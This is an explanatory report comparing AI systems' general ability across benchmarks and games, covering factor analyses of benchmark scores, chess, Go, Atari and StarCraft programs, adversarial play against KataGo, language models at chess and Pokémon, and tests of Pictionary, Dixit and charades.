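Zhu used a larger and newer sample, taken from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026. It covered 421 configurations (a model at different reasoning settings counts more than once), of which 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first factor accounted for 74.5 percent of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Adjusting for release date lowered this to 59.6 percent, though the size of that drop is very uncertain.

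Zhu also tested prediction directly by leaving out one of four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid or agentic work, and predicting its scores from the other 11. Release timing and model size alone accounted for 46 percent of the variation in the missing scores. The average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77 percent, and three separate factors accounted for only slightly more, 81 percent. The 77 percent is probably somewhat too high, because the other 11 benchmarks included the remaining economic ones and some of the 96 configurations were near-duplicates.

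### Games and interactive tests

Most of these benchmarks consist of questions or office-like tasks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the model sorts cards by a hidden rule and has to detect when the rule changes. In another, it searches boxes for tokens without reopening boxes it has ruled out. The third is a set of pattern puzzles. The models' combined scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks.

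The picture version of the pattern puzzles was an exception, correlating at only 0.09 with that average but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles. This could mean that visual reasoning is partly separate from what standard benchmarks measure. However, the 0.87 comes from only six models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.99.

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) used eight models' scores in language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding to predict their rankings on each of six video games. The predictions correlated with the actual rankings at 0.83 to 0.93 for Tetris, Candy Crush, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the courtroom game Ace Attorney. These correlations are limited evidence that the scores predict game performance, because a formula with five weights and a constant can fit eight models closely even if the relationship is weak.

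The predictions failed for Super Mario Bros. (0.30) and the number puzzle 2048 (0.25). These games may require abilities that the other tests don't measure, but noise is at least as likely to explain the failures. In Super Mario Bros., GPT-4.1 averaged 2,126 points of distance over three runs with a standard deviation of 1,778, and no test could predict such an unstable ranking. In 2048, many models scored only slightly above random play.

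### Two rankings from the ARC Prize table

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, publishes models' scores on both ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles stand still, and ARC-AGI-3, whose puzzles are unfamiliar games. Seven of its 2026 entries are:

| Model | Date listed | ARC-AGI-2 | Rank | ARC-AGI-3 | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 95.8% | 1 | 100.00% | 1 |
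| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 93.8% | 2 | 97.72% | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 9 | 92.5% | 3 | 7.78% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 90.4% | 4 | 30.16% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 28 | 83.9% | 5 | 72.44% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | October 17 | 78.1% | 6 | 5.81% | 7 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 21 | 61.4% | 7 | 10.05% | 5 |

The ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 rankings agree on the top two models and on the order of 16 of the 21 possible pairs. GPT-5.6 is in three of the five pairs that the rankings order differently. It beats Claude Sonnet 5.5 by almost nine percentage points on ARC-AGI-2, but Sonnet scores more than nine times as high on ARC-AGI-3. Judging by ARC-AGI-2 scores alone, one would expect GPT-5.6 to score close to Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3's games, but it scored 90 points lower.

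These seven include the most striking reversals, but across all 19 entries from July to November 2026 with both scores, the rank correlation is about 0.89. A model's ARC-AGI-2 score therefore predicts its rough rank on ARC-AGI-3 well but predicts its score there poorly.

Release date may explain part of the gap between GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 5.5, since Sonnet came out 11 weeks later and Anthropic had more time to work on this kind of game. But it does not explain why Grok 4.7 beat a DeepSeek model listed almost four weeks later.

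The harness, the software around a model, can also differ between rows of the ARC Prize table. The table does not list harnesses, so a reversal might reflect the harness and not the model. In *lmgame-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat OpenAI's o1 at Ace Attorney by 8 points to 3 without a harness and lost by 7 to 16 with one, although each result came from a single run. Some rows also combine several versions of a model. The GPT-5.6 row covers three, so its two scores may come from different versions.

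### What a common factor can show

A common factor is good evidence that, among the models tested, those that do well on some benchmarks tend to do well on the rest, but it does not show why. Larger models score higher across benchmarks, and Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between general ability and model size. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and their developers try to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Psychologists have a similar dispute about the cause of *g*, the common factor in people's test scores. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that different tests draw on overlapping sets of small mental processes, with no single ability behind them.

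The factor also describes differences between models, not how a single model changes. Training a model to play a game better may not improve its mathematics, even if models that are good at one are usually good at the other. Similarly, households with two cars are more likely to own a dishwasher because richer households are more likely to have both, but buying a second car does not lead a household to buy a dishwasher.

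*lmgame-Bench* reports that training a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a simple version of Sokoban improved its scores on some other tasks, though the gains were far from general. Its success rate at Sokoban rose from 11.3 to 24.2 percent. It also improved at a small version of Tetris it had not practised (9.0 to 17.6), at a planning task with blocks on a grid (9.0 to 29.5) and at a simulated shopping task (7.0 to 19.1). Its score on school mathematics barely changed, from 89.5 to 89.0, and its score on writing database queries fell from 25.0 to 17.5. These results come from one small model, and larger ones might transfer more.

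A strong common factor also doesn't mean that models are near human level. Adding 20 points to every score in a table, or subtracting 20, leaves the correlations unchanged, so a group of very weak models could show a stronger general factor than people do.

The results also apply only to the kinds of tasks and systems in the sample. If no benchmark in a set involves repairing a bicycle, a high score on the common factor is not direct evidence about bicycle repair. Nearly all the systems in these studies are general-purpose language models, which can attempt every test. AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind built to play Go, could not have attempted the rest, so its skill at Go predicted nothing about its ability to do other tasks. A Go score might predict a good deal about a language model that learned the game along with many other things.

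## What mastering a single game has shown: chess, Go, Atari and StarCraft

The programs that first beat champions at chess and Go could do nothing else, although some of their methods worked on other games. The famous results also differ in how much practice each program needed and which people it beat.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue chose its moves by search. A search program works through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. It scores the positions at the end of each line, then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning saves much of the work. Suppose the program has calculated that one move leaves it a pawn ahead. If a second move allows a reply that loses it a knight, it can reject the second move without examining the other replies.

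The chess computer Deep Blue had 480 chips built for chess, according to Campbell, Hoane and Hsu's *Deep Blue* (2001). In its longer searches during the 1997 match, it examined an average of 126 million positions per second (IBM's *Deep Blue* gives 200 million). In three minutes it could search every line of play about 12 moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, and it followed forcing lines further.

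Deep Blue used human knowledge of chess to score positions, judging them by more than 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. After Kasparov beat an earlier version 4–2 in 1996, the team spent most of its time on this scoring system and added features to fix weaknesses those games had exposed. Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch 3.5–2.5. Kasparov was the strongest possible human baseline, but a one-point margin over six games was weak evidence that the machine was the better player. Later programs were clearly better than the best human players.

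Alpha-beta search carried over to other games, including shogi (Japanese chess), but experts had to write new scoring features for each game. According to *Learning to Play*, no one managed to write good ones for Go.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, got around this problem by learning from records of human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then produced AlphaZero, which applied the same idea to chess, shogi and Go. It learns as follows:

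1. A neural network, which starts with random settings, looks at a position. It gives each legal move a probability and estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. The program explores many lines of play from that position. It favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions, and that it has not yet tried much.
3. It plays one of the moves that the search visited most, and does the same for the other side until the game ends.
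4. Training adjusts the network so that its estimates move closer to the actual result, and its move probabilities move closer to the search's preferences.
5. The improved network plays the next games.

Step 4 reduces the quantity

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

z is the result of the game and v is the network's estimate of it. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is 0.64. With an estimate of 0.8, it would be 0.04. In the second term, **p** holds the network's move probabilities and **π** holds the search's. If the network gave a move 10 percent and the search gave it 60 percent, training raises the network's figure. The last term keeps the network's settings, θ, from growing too large. Because the search looks ahead, it usually chooses better moves than the network's first guess, so it keeps giving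 the network slightly better play to learn from.

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero in 100-game matches against leading programs, with one minute per move:

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (three days' training) | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero searched much more selectively than Stockfish, examining about 80,000 chess positions per second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate practice games, which would have taken a single chip more than two years.

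AlphaZero played no people in these matches, but it beat programs that were already stronger than people, which is convincing evidence that it was superhuman at chess and Go. Its margin over Stockfish is less certain because the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware.

Silver and colleagues used almost the same method for each game but trained a separate network each time, so skill at one game did not transfer to another. The chess network could not play Go. Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange* calls AlphaZero brittle for this reason. The method also depends on exact rules, a clear result and a vast number of easily generated practice games, which few everyday tasks offer.

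Its influence within chess was large. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) recounts that Stockfish itself later replaced its hand-written scoring with a neural network.

### Agent57 and the Atari scale

Researchers have used games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, to test whether one learning method can cope with many different games. They usually report results as a human-normalised score:

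$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}} \times 100\%$$

Random play scores 0 percent and the human baseline scores 100 percent. If random play earns 200 points in a game, the baseline player earns 5,200 and a program earns 15,200, the program's score is (15,200 − 200) ÷ (5,200 − 200), or 300 percent.

DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) beat the human baseline on all 57 Atari games in the standard set. Beating the baseline on every game is a stricter test than a high average, which a program can reach with very high scores on a few games while failing at others.

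The baseline is weak, however. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes it as a beginner's level and puts human world records on the same scale, where the median record was about 4,400 percent. In the invented game above, a record at that level would be 220,200 points, and using it as the baseline would reduce the program's score from 300 percent to 6.8 percent. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues on these grounds that beating the usual baseline on all 57 games does not justify the word "superhuman".

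Agent57 also needed a great deal of practice. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists its scores after 90 billion frames of each game, or about 48 years of continuous play at 60 frames per second. Its score at Alien was about 3,100 points after one billion frames and 253,000 after 90 billion. A newer program, MEME, reached 41,000 at Alien after 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and in the same time it beat Agent57's final score at Bowling. MEME learned much faster than Agent57, but a person still needs far less than 39 days of continuous play to become competent at an Atari game.

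### AlphaStar and the terms of a fair match

StarCraft II is a war game in which both players act at once, can command hundreds of units and cannot see most of what the opponent is doing. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that a player has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

Their program, AlphaStar, began by imitating recorded human games, which was enough to place it above 84 percent of ranked players. It then trained for 44 days in a league of programs. Ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. The league therefore included "exploiters", which were trained only to find weaknesses in the main programs so that those programs would learn to fix them. Nearly 900 versions took part. Even in an earlier and shorter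 run, each program experienced up to 200 years of play, according to *AI and Wargaming* (2020).

A computer could win at StarCraft through speed alone, or by watching the whole map at once. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster* notes that in AlphaStar's first victories over professionals, made public in January 2019, it played only one of the game's three races and had more favourable conditions than in a later test. For that test, the researchers made it look through a movable camera, as people do, and limited how often it could act. Packt Hub gives the limit as 22 non-duplicate actions every five seconds, or 264 a minute. Professionals make more than 300 a minute, according to Scientific American, though that figure may include repeated clicks.

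Under these limits, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public server, on the same maps as everyone else, and finished above 99.8 percent of ranked players with each of the three races (DeepMind, 2019). Speed explained only part of its success. In the researchers' experiments, a stricter limit on speed made the program weaker, but so did a looser one, possibly because it then practised fast skirmishes instead of varied strategies.

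About two in 1,000 ranked players were still better than AlphaStar, so it was an elite player but not a champion. The final version played only 30 games with each race, against opponents who did not know who they were facing and could not study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not measure how well AlphaStar would perform against people who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

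### A weak player that beat a superhuman one

KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program solely to beat it. The adversary played against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning, and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

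The first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and a simple rule about passing stopped it. The researchers then trained another adversary against the corrected program, which led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

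The second adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a search setting that makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Yet the adversary lost to human amateurs.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. Playing online, the researcher won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program, and won even after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would be almost certain to beat any opponent. Other people used the same trick against several other leading Go programs.

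KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon won almost nothing, but after further training it won 47 percent of games against the corrected KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

- **More practice on ring positions.** A new adversary won 56 percent of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even with a very deep search.
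- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The resulting program rarely lost to the attacks it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent as much computing, beat it in 81 percent of games at a moderate search setting.
- **A different type of neural network.** It was also vulnerable to the ring trick.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn about a shape that none of them uses. More computing power made KataGo harder to beat by allowing deeper search, but none of the three defences made it safe.

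These experiments show that a program can be superhuman on average without being reliably superhuman. Suppose a program wins 99.9 percent of its games against ordinary opponents but only 3 percent against those who know a trick for beating it. If one opponent in 1,000 knows the trick, the program wins 99.8 percent of its games overall. If half of them know it, the program wins about 51 percent. A rating or a match against a champion measures average strength, but testing reliability requires a determined search for weaknesses.

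The experiments show that KataGo lacked a piece of Go knowledge that beginners can pick up, even if the test was arguably unfair. No human champion has had to face an opponent trained over huge numbers of games against a frozen copy of their mind, and a champion might have hidden weaknesses too, which is a good reason not to demand perfection from a program. But amateurs can quickly learn to defend against the ring trick, whereas KataGo kept losing to variations of it after extra training.

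### Language models at chess

Chess and Go programs are now far stronger than people, so newer tests measure general-purpose language models, which weren't designed for board games. In 2025 most of them played badly. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that only one of the models it rated, OpenAI's o3, did better than the average Chess.com player, who was rated 611. The world's top player, Magnus Carlsen, was rated 2,839.

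By October 2026 the models had improved a lot. Bhaskar and colleagues had each model play 32 games against chess programs of known strength and converted the results to the rating scale of Lichess, another chess website:

| Player | Lichess rating |
| --- | --- |
| Median grandmaster | 2,730 |
| Median International Master | 2,560 |
| Median FIDE Master | 2,470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,071 |

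Both models were still some way below the median titled player, and they were unreliable. In about 13 percent of 1,000 positions from human games, GPT-5.6 Sol's first choice was a mistake, meaning a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10 percent. At that rate it would make about five mistakes in a 40-move game.

Bhaskar and colleagues also connected a small language model to a specialised chess network, and the combination reached a rating of 2,697, close to the median grandmaster. Most of its strength depended on the chess network. When they removed that network from an early version, the rating fell from 1,782 to 514.

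Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's data-science contest platform, run a public Game Arena where language models play each other. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers 39 models and 147,015 contests in ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and a word-association game. Google's own Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first both overall and at chess, where it was rated 333 points above the older Gemini 3.1 Pro. A player with that lead should score about 87 percent of the points against the weaker one.

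The arena's chess ratings are set relative to the weakest model and include no people, so they don't directly show how Carbon compares with humans. Adding 333 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's Lichess rating gives Carbon a rating of about 2,530, between the median FIDE Master and the median International Master. This is a rough guess, because the two studies used different opponents and settings.

The arena provides better evidence of general ability than a chess title does, because the same model plays chess, poker and bargaining games without separate training for each. A model's skill still varies between games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked eighth overall and sixth at checkers, but 26th at chess.

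### Pokémon and the help a harness gives

In a Pokémon battle, players choose attacks for their creatures without knowing everything about the other side's team. An early language-model player, PokéLLMon, won 49 percent of its online battles against people, but this does not by itself show that it played at human level. *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) points out that the website matches players of similar strength, so anyone not far below human level will win about half the time.

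*PokéChamp* (Karten, Nguyen and Jin, 2025) shows how much the harness can matter. It searches ahead, much as Deep Blue did, and uses a language model to suggest moves, predict the opponent's replies and judge who is ahead. With this harness and no extra training, Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, won 64 percent of its Pokémon battles against PokéLLMon running on the much larger GPT-4o. Karten and colleagues estimate that their system would rank among the top 10 to 30 percent of human players, though some of that skill comes from the search procedure, which people wrote.

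Finishing a Pokémon game takes a person many hours of exploring and remembering, while a single battle lasts minutes. Liu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *PokéAI*, designed a harness for playing all of Pokémon Red, with separate components to plan the next task, carry it out and check whether it worked. They began with the battle component, which won 80.8 percent of 50 encounters with wild creatures, about 6 percent below an experienced human player. With so few encounters, that gap could be luck. Winning these battles is also one of the easier parts of the game, so the result is weak evidence that the system could finish it.

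## Tests of Pictionary and charades

In chess the board shows who won. In Pictionary and charades two players succeed or fail together, so when a person and a program win, the person may deserve most of the credit. Researchers have therefore mostly tested separate parts of these games:

- recognising what a drawing or mime stands for
- producing a drawing or mime that a person can recognise
- revising it when the partner guesses wrong
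- judging what the partner knows, and so which clues will work

Skill at one part of these games does not guarantee skill at another. Most people can recognise a caricature of a famous politician, but few can draw one.

### Recognising a drawing

*Sketch-a-Net that Beats Humans* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2015) reported that a program called Sketch-a-Net named 74.9 percent of sketches correctly, compared with 73.1 percent for people in an earlier study. The test used 20,000 sketches by 1,350 online workers, 80 for each of 250 everyday objects.

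Sketch-a-Net was a small neural network designed for line drawings. In a photograph, texture helps tell an eye from a button, but in a sketch both may be plain circles. The designers therefore made the network process larger patches of the image than photo-recognition networks usually did. They also gave it the early, middle and late strokes as separate images, because people tend to draw an outline before the details. They trained five copies on sketches with different amounts of blur and combined the results. A single copy scored 72.6 percent, slightly below the human score.

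The task was much narrower than guessing in Pictionary. Sketch-a-Net chose from 250 fixed labels, whereas a Pictionary player has to consider almost any word. It also trained on two thirds of the collection that its test sketches came from, which gave it about 53 labelled examples of each object.

People named only 2.5 percent of the seagull sketches correctly, compared with 23.9 percent for Sketch-a-Net, because they usually chose another kind of bird. The other labels included "pigeon", "flying bird" and "standing bird", so a sketch of a gull in flight fit more than one label. Across these four labels, the network averaged 42.5 percent and people 24.8 percent. The four labels make up less than 2 percent of the total but account for about a sixth of the network's overall lead. Sketch-a-Net had probably learned which label went with which style of bird in this collection. In a real game,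 someone who wrongly guessed "pigeon" could try "seagull" next.

Pictionary players also draw in a hurry, and a hurried drawing can look like several things. *SEVA* (Mukherjee, Huey et al., 2023) tested whether computer vision models interpret such drawings as people do. More than 5,000 people drew 128 kinds of object from photographs, with 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds for each drawing. Other people then guessed what 8,192 of the sketches showed, choosing from 1,854 labels. Their guesses were exactly right 3 percent of the time for the four-second sketches and 20 percent of the time for the 32-second ones.

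The researchers trained a simple classifier on the output of each of 17 vision models. These classifiers chose from only 128 labels, so their accuracy cannot be compared directly with people's. Mukherjee and colleagues instead compared which sketches caused trouble and how widely the answers varied. They measured variety by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here p is the share of answers that name a particular object. If everyone says "lion", the entropy is 0. If half say "lion" and half say "dog", it is 1, and with four equally common answers, it is 2.

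Like people, the models gave more varied answers to sketchier drawings, but none matched the pattern of human answers nearly as well as people matched one another. This gap matters for drawing as well as guessing, because a drawer has to predict what a person will see. A model that is accurate overall but misreads different sketches than people do could easily overestimate how clear its own drawing is. These were vision models from 2023 or earlier, and most were trained on photographs, so the result is only weak evidence about current systems.

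Mukherjee and colleagues also tested drawing, using CLIPasso, a program that turns a photograph into a sketch with a set number of strokes. People recognised its sketches about as often as human sketches made under comparable limits. But when CLIPasso used few strokes, its sketches suggested different objects to people than hurried human sketches did. CLIPasso also worked from a photograph, whereas a Pictionary player given the word "hiring" must first decide what to draw.

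### Iconary, a whole game with human partners

In Iconary, the Allen Institute's online game, players produce, recognise and revise pictures. The drawer sees a phrase and illustrates it by arranging icons, which can be resized, rotated or flipped. The guesser sees the picture and the phrase, with blanks in place of the main words. After each guess, the game shows which words were right. A guesser who is stuck can hand the turn back, and the drawer then changes the picture. The pair has four minutes.

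Clark and colleagues paid more than 900 online workers to play nearly 60,000 games, and used about 56,000 of them to train AI players. The phrases in the games described scenes in photographs and averaged 5.4 words. For a harder test, staff rewrote some phrases to include words that were missing from the training games, such as "bookmarks", "enchilada" and "graduating". Human pairs won about 77 percent of games with familiar words and 54 percent with new ones. About two thirds of the new-word games needed more than one drawing, compared with one third of the others.

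Both AI players were versions of T5, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Software gave the guesser a list of the drawing's icons, such as "huge comet, 2 smoke, telescope, huge dome", instead of an image, and the guesser filled in the blanks to give "meteor destroying an observatory". The drawer turned a phrase into a list of icons with a position, size and angle for each.

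At first the guesser, T5, kept choosing words from its training games, even when they did not fit the drawing. The researchers made it more likely to choose unfamiliar words and shortened the training, so that it would retain more of the vocabulary from its pretraining on text. With these and a few smaller changes, its win rate on new words rose from 54.0 to 62.9 percent. In an automatic test on recorded human games, T5 solved 37 percent of the games with new words, while a model without pretraining solved none.

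The main results came from games with human partners, who were not told whether they were playing with a person or a program:

| Task | AI win rate | All human players | Top quarter of human players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing, familiar words | 96.0% | 75.9% | – |
| Guessing, new words | 62.9% | 53.8% | 67.5% |
| Drawing, familiar words | 68.3% | 75.9% | – |
| Drawing, new words | 41.7% | 54.1% | 62.7% |

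Each AI figure comes from about 300 games. The margin of error for a win rate p over n games is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points for the guesser's 62.9 percent. The guesser's lead over the average player on new words is therefore probably real, but its 4.6-point deficit against the top quarter of players could be luck. The drawer's 21-point deficit is far too large to be luck.

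AI players also respond faster than people, so the table counts only the first 20 guesses or four drawings. Without that limit, the guesser won 66.6 percent of new-word games, one percentage point behind the top quarter of human players.

Some of the AI's play was impressive. The guesser worked out "apprentice" from icons of a baby, an adult and a knife. To convey "origami", the drawer used sushi, presumably to suggest Japan, and a turning symbol, then added a sheet of paper after its partner guessed "folds". Neither word had appeared in the training games.

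Many of the drawer's failures were more basic. Clark and colleagues examined 100 games it had lost and found that in 32 it drew nothing at all for the new word. In about half of the 100, it drew something related but too vague. For "hiring", for example, it drew money, though a better drawer would have anticipated that this could equally mean buying or selling.

The drawer also had little information to guide its revisions. It received the phrase, with the words its partner had already guessed marked, but not the wrong guesses. A person who drew money for "hiring" and saw the guess "buying" might add a job interview. The program's input showed only that "hiring" was still missing. Its win rate rose from 19.7 percent after one drawing to 41.7 percent after four, but its partner also had more chances to guess, so the rise is weak evidence of skilful revision.

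Clark and colleagues did not count games between two AI players, because these pairs often won with drawings that people would not understand. Two programs with similar training can associate a picture with a word when no person would, so a high score in such games would not show that either program could play Pictionary with people.

Iconary also suggests that guessing is a weak test of general intelligence. In 2021, a language model adapted to this one game guessed better than the average player, although it could do little besides fill in blanks. The result does show that knowledge learned from text can transfer to a game about pictures.

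### Freehand drawing against the clock

*Sketchtopia* (Khan and Sarvadevabhatla, 2025) tested a version closer to the party game. The drawer sketches freehand for up to two minutes, and the partner can guess at any time. Players can also send reaction icons, for example to show that a guess is close. The researchers collected about 20,000 games from 916 people, with 200 target words, and built two AI players called GuessBot and DrawBot. People who played with the bots did not know their partner was a program.

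Human pairs won 85.5 percent of the test games. GuessBot and its human partners won 81.7 percent, but DrawBot and its partners won only 51.6 percent. As in Iconary, the program was much better at guessing than at drawing.

GuessBot's score is less impressive than it looks because the program searches earlier games for a similar drawing at a similar moment and repeats what a person guessed then. Like the program Chollet imagined, it depends on stored responses. This works well when there are only 200 target words, but GuessBot could not guess "enchilada" if nobody had guessed it in the stored games.

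DrawBot is based on the image generator Stable Diffusion, which the researchers adapted to add strokes to an existing sketch. It takes earlier guesses and the time left into account. Its win rate was 74 percent for nouns, 56 percent for verbs and 30 percent for adjectives. People also found adjectives hardest, but they won 79 percent of adjective games across the whole collection.

Adjectives are hard to draw because they have no shape. To convey "loud", a player might draw a crying baby, but the partner may guess "baby". Adding a parent covering both ears might make the partner think about the noise. Khan and Sarvadevabhatla think image models struggle with adjectives because most of them learned from pictures of objects rather than pictures of qualities that many objects share.

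The researchers also measured how guessers responded to the drawer's reactions. GuessBot's next guess was closer in meaning to the target than its previous one after 46 percent of the reactions, compared with 40 percent for people. This is only weak evidence that GuessBot used the reactions well, because the drawing often continued between guesses, and a more complete drawing would improve the next guess anyway.

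Khan and Sarvadevabhatla also tried general-purpose vision-language models as guessers. They found the answers wordy and too slow for a live game but did not report a score, so their test does not show how often those models, let alone current ones, would have guessed the right word.

### Correcting a picture and predicting a partner

The more recent *The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, 2026) tested revision with AI as both describer and artist. One model sees a target picture and describes it to an image generator, which cannot see the target. The describer then compares the generated image with the target and writes a correction. This can continue for up to ten turns. The 140 targets included simple shapes, geometry diagrams, graphs and photographs.

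As a describer, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about one point higher than Qwen3-VL, a smaller open model, on a ten-point scale of similarity. Whether GPT-5.2's corrections helped depended on the image generator, which can spoil other parts of a picture while making a good correction. With Google's Gemini 3.1 image model, the pictures tended to improve over several turns. With OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 they did not, and in about a third of games the last picture was worse than the first.

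Most of those scores came from AI judges, which were not very reliable. When people compared the first and last pictures in one set of games, the best AI judge agreed with them only 61 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for random guessing.

The task was also easier than revising in Pictionary in one important way, because Hakimov and colleagues let the describer see what the generator had drawn, so it could compare the two pictures and say what was wrong. In Pictionary, the drawer sees only a wrong guess and has to work out what caused it. If the word is "beach" and the partner says "desert", the drawer needs to realise that the partner saw the sand but not the sea, and then correct the mistake without using words.

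The board game Dixit tests the ability to predict what other people will understand. Each player has a hand of dreamlike pictures. One player, the storyteller, secretly chooses a picture and writes a caption for it. The others each add a picture from their hands that fits the caption, then vote on which one was the storyteller's. The storyteller scores three points if some but not all of them choose correctly, and nothing otherwise.

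A good caption therefore has to be neither too obvious nor too obscure. Suppose three other players each have a chance p of finding the right picture, and they choose independently. The storyteller's expected score is

$$3\left(1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3\right)$$

This is 2.25 points when p is 50 percent, but only about 0.8 when p is 90 percent. A caption that just describes the picture usually scores few points.

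In *Can They Dixit?*, Balepur, Nguyen and Ki (2025) had five models and a random player compete in 20 games. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest average, 29.25 points, and the random player averaged 8.85. The three researchers then played three games against GPT-4o mini, a smaller, weaker model. They averaged 30.3, 25.7 and 20.3 points, and the model averaged 22.0.

The model's choices matched each researcher's about half the time, roughly as often as the researchers' choices matched one another's. But its captions tended to describe the picture literally, while people used more abstract captions that drew on outside knowledge.

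Three games are too few to rank the players with confidence. The human players had also written a paper together, so they may have shared references that the model could not know. Such references are an advantage in Dixit and Pictionary, where friends often win with a clue that would puzzle a stranger. Balepur and colleagues did show that a 2024 model could predict other players' choices far better than chance. But Dixit depends on predicting what a group is likely to think, while success in Pictionary often depends on what one particular partner knows.

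### Recognising a mime

Charades has the same four parts as Pictionary, but most of the research covers only recognition. In *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?*, Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025) used motion capture to record two actors miming actions such as playing a violin or shooting a basketball. They transferred the movements to animated characters and produced 86 short performances. Animation let them change the character, camera angle or background without changing the movement.

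Sixty people at the University of Southern California and six vision-language models tried to name the actions. The table shows how often people and the two best models were right when they had to answer in their own words:

| Version | People | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o Mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blank background | 89.5% | 19.8% | 11.6% |
| Matching background | 89.2% | 51.2% | 39.5% |
| Misleading background | 93.4% | 12.8% | 3.5% |
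| Character in a spacesuit, blank background | 93.8% | 8.1% | 8.1% |

The background had little effect on people but a large effect on the models. A basketball court helped the models identify a basketball shot, while a concert hall led Gemini to mistake climbing for conducting an orchestra. On ordinary videos of the same actions, with real objects and settings, the models did about as well as people. They could recognise a person lifting a barbell in a gym, but not the same movement without the barbell and the gym.

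The researchers also read Gemini's explanations to find out where it went wrong. With a blank background, most of its errors began with misperceiving the movement. It described the movement only partly correctly in 54 percent of cases and completely incorrectly in another 16 percent. In 13 percent, it described the movement correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, it described an arm swinging forward to release a ball, but guessed bowling instead of a baseball pitch.

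The models scored higher on multiple-choice questions, which gave them options that charades players do not have. With four options, Gemini chose correctly 52.3 percent of the time and people 99.6 percent. After three worked examples, GPT-4o Mini's multiple-choice score rose from 41.9 to 74.4 percent, but its score for free answers fell slightly, from 11.6 to 9.3 percent. The examples may have helped it eliminate options without improving its ability to recognise a mime.

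The human scores are probably somewhat inflated. Cho and colleagues kept a performance only if at least two of three researchers independently gave it the same label, which removed mimes that people found unclear. But this selection cannot explain why the models depended so heavily on the background, because every version used the same movements.

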